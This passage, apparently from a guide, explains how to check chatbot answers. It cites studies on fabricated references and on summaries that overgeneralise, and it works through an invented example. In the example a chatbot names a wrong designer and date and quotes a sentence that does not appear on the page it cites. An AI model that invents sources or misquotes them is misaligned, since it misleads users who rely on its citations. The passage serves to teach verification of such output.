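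Models' references are more often real than they used to be, at least in short lists. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* reports that, on four cardiology topics, none of the tools tested invented a reference when asked for up to ten, although some titles and authors' names had small errors. In longer lists of clinical studies, ten of ChatGPT-5's references (17 percent) could not be traced. All ten came after the eleventh item, and nine were on a broad topic where research was still emerging. Asking for three sources is therefore safer than asking for thirty. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* notes that looking for references that don't exist also wastes other people's time, including librarians'.

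A genuine source may still not say what the model claims. Illingworth says that invented references have almost stopped, but that summaries now often go further than the source, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause. Illingworth cites a comparison covering 100 medical articles, which found that summaries by three models were nearly five times as likely as summaries by experts to contain broad generalisations. The reader therefore has to check that the source makes the same claim about the same place, period and group of people, not just that it mentions the same topic or number.

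This check fails when the source is wrong, because a page that repeats a rumour will support an answer that repeats it. The reader can sometimes trace the claim to its original source, but that takes longer than two minutes, and the page may no longer exist. The check also can't help with statements that have no citation, unless the reader asks for one.

### One question through all three checks

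In this invented example, a user asks a chatbot who designed the boathouse in the fictional town of Port Ansel, and it replies that Robert Hale designed it in 1911.

The user first asks the model for search terms, without mentioning Hale, and gets "lifeboat house", "boat shed", "slipway" and "harbour board minutes". A search for "Port Ansel boat shed" returns only holiday rentals. "Port Ansel lifeboat house" leads to a local history page, which says the harbour board paid for the building in 1908 and names the builder but not a designer. The chatbot's date now looks wrong, and the searches have so far found no support for the designer it named.

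Next, the user asks the question again in four new conversations, twice with "designed" and twice with "drew up the plans for". The answers are Hale, Lindqvist, "I don't know" and Moreau. Because these answers differ, the first answer was probably a guess, though one of the names could still be right.

Finally, the user asks the chatbot for the source of its first answer and the exact sentence. It links to a real guidebook page and quotes "Hale's boathouse of 1911", but those words aren't on the page. On the page, Hale is the designer of the lighthouse, and the boathouse appears in the next paragraph as a good place for lunch. The user can now report that the boathouse dates from 1908 and that they found no record of its designer.

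All three checks can miss an error that many websites have copied. If the guidebook had wrongly credited the lighthouse to Moreau and the mistake had spread, a search would find many pages naming Moreau, the chatbot would probably name Moreau every time, and the page it cited would contain the claim word for word. To find the error, the user would need a record older than the guidebook, such as the plans Hale signed.
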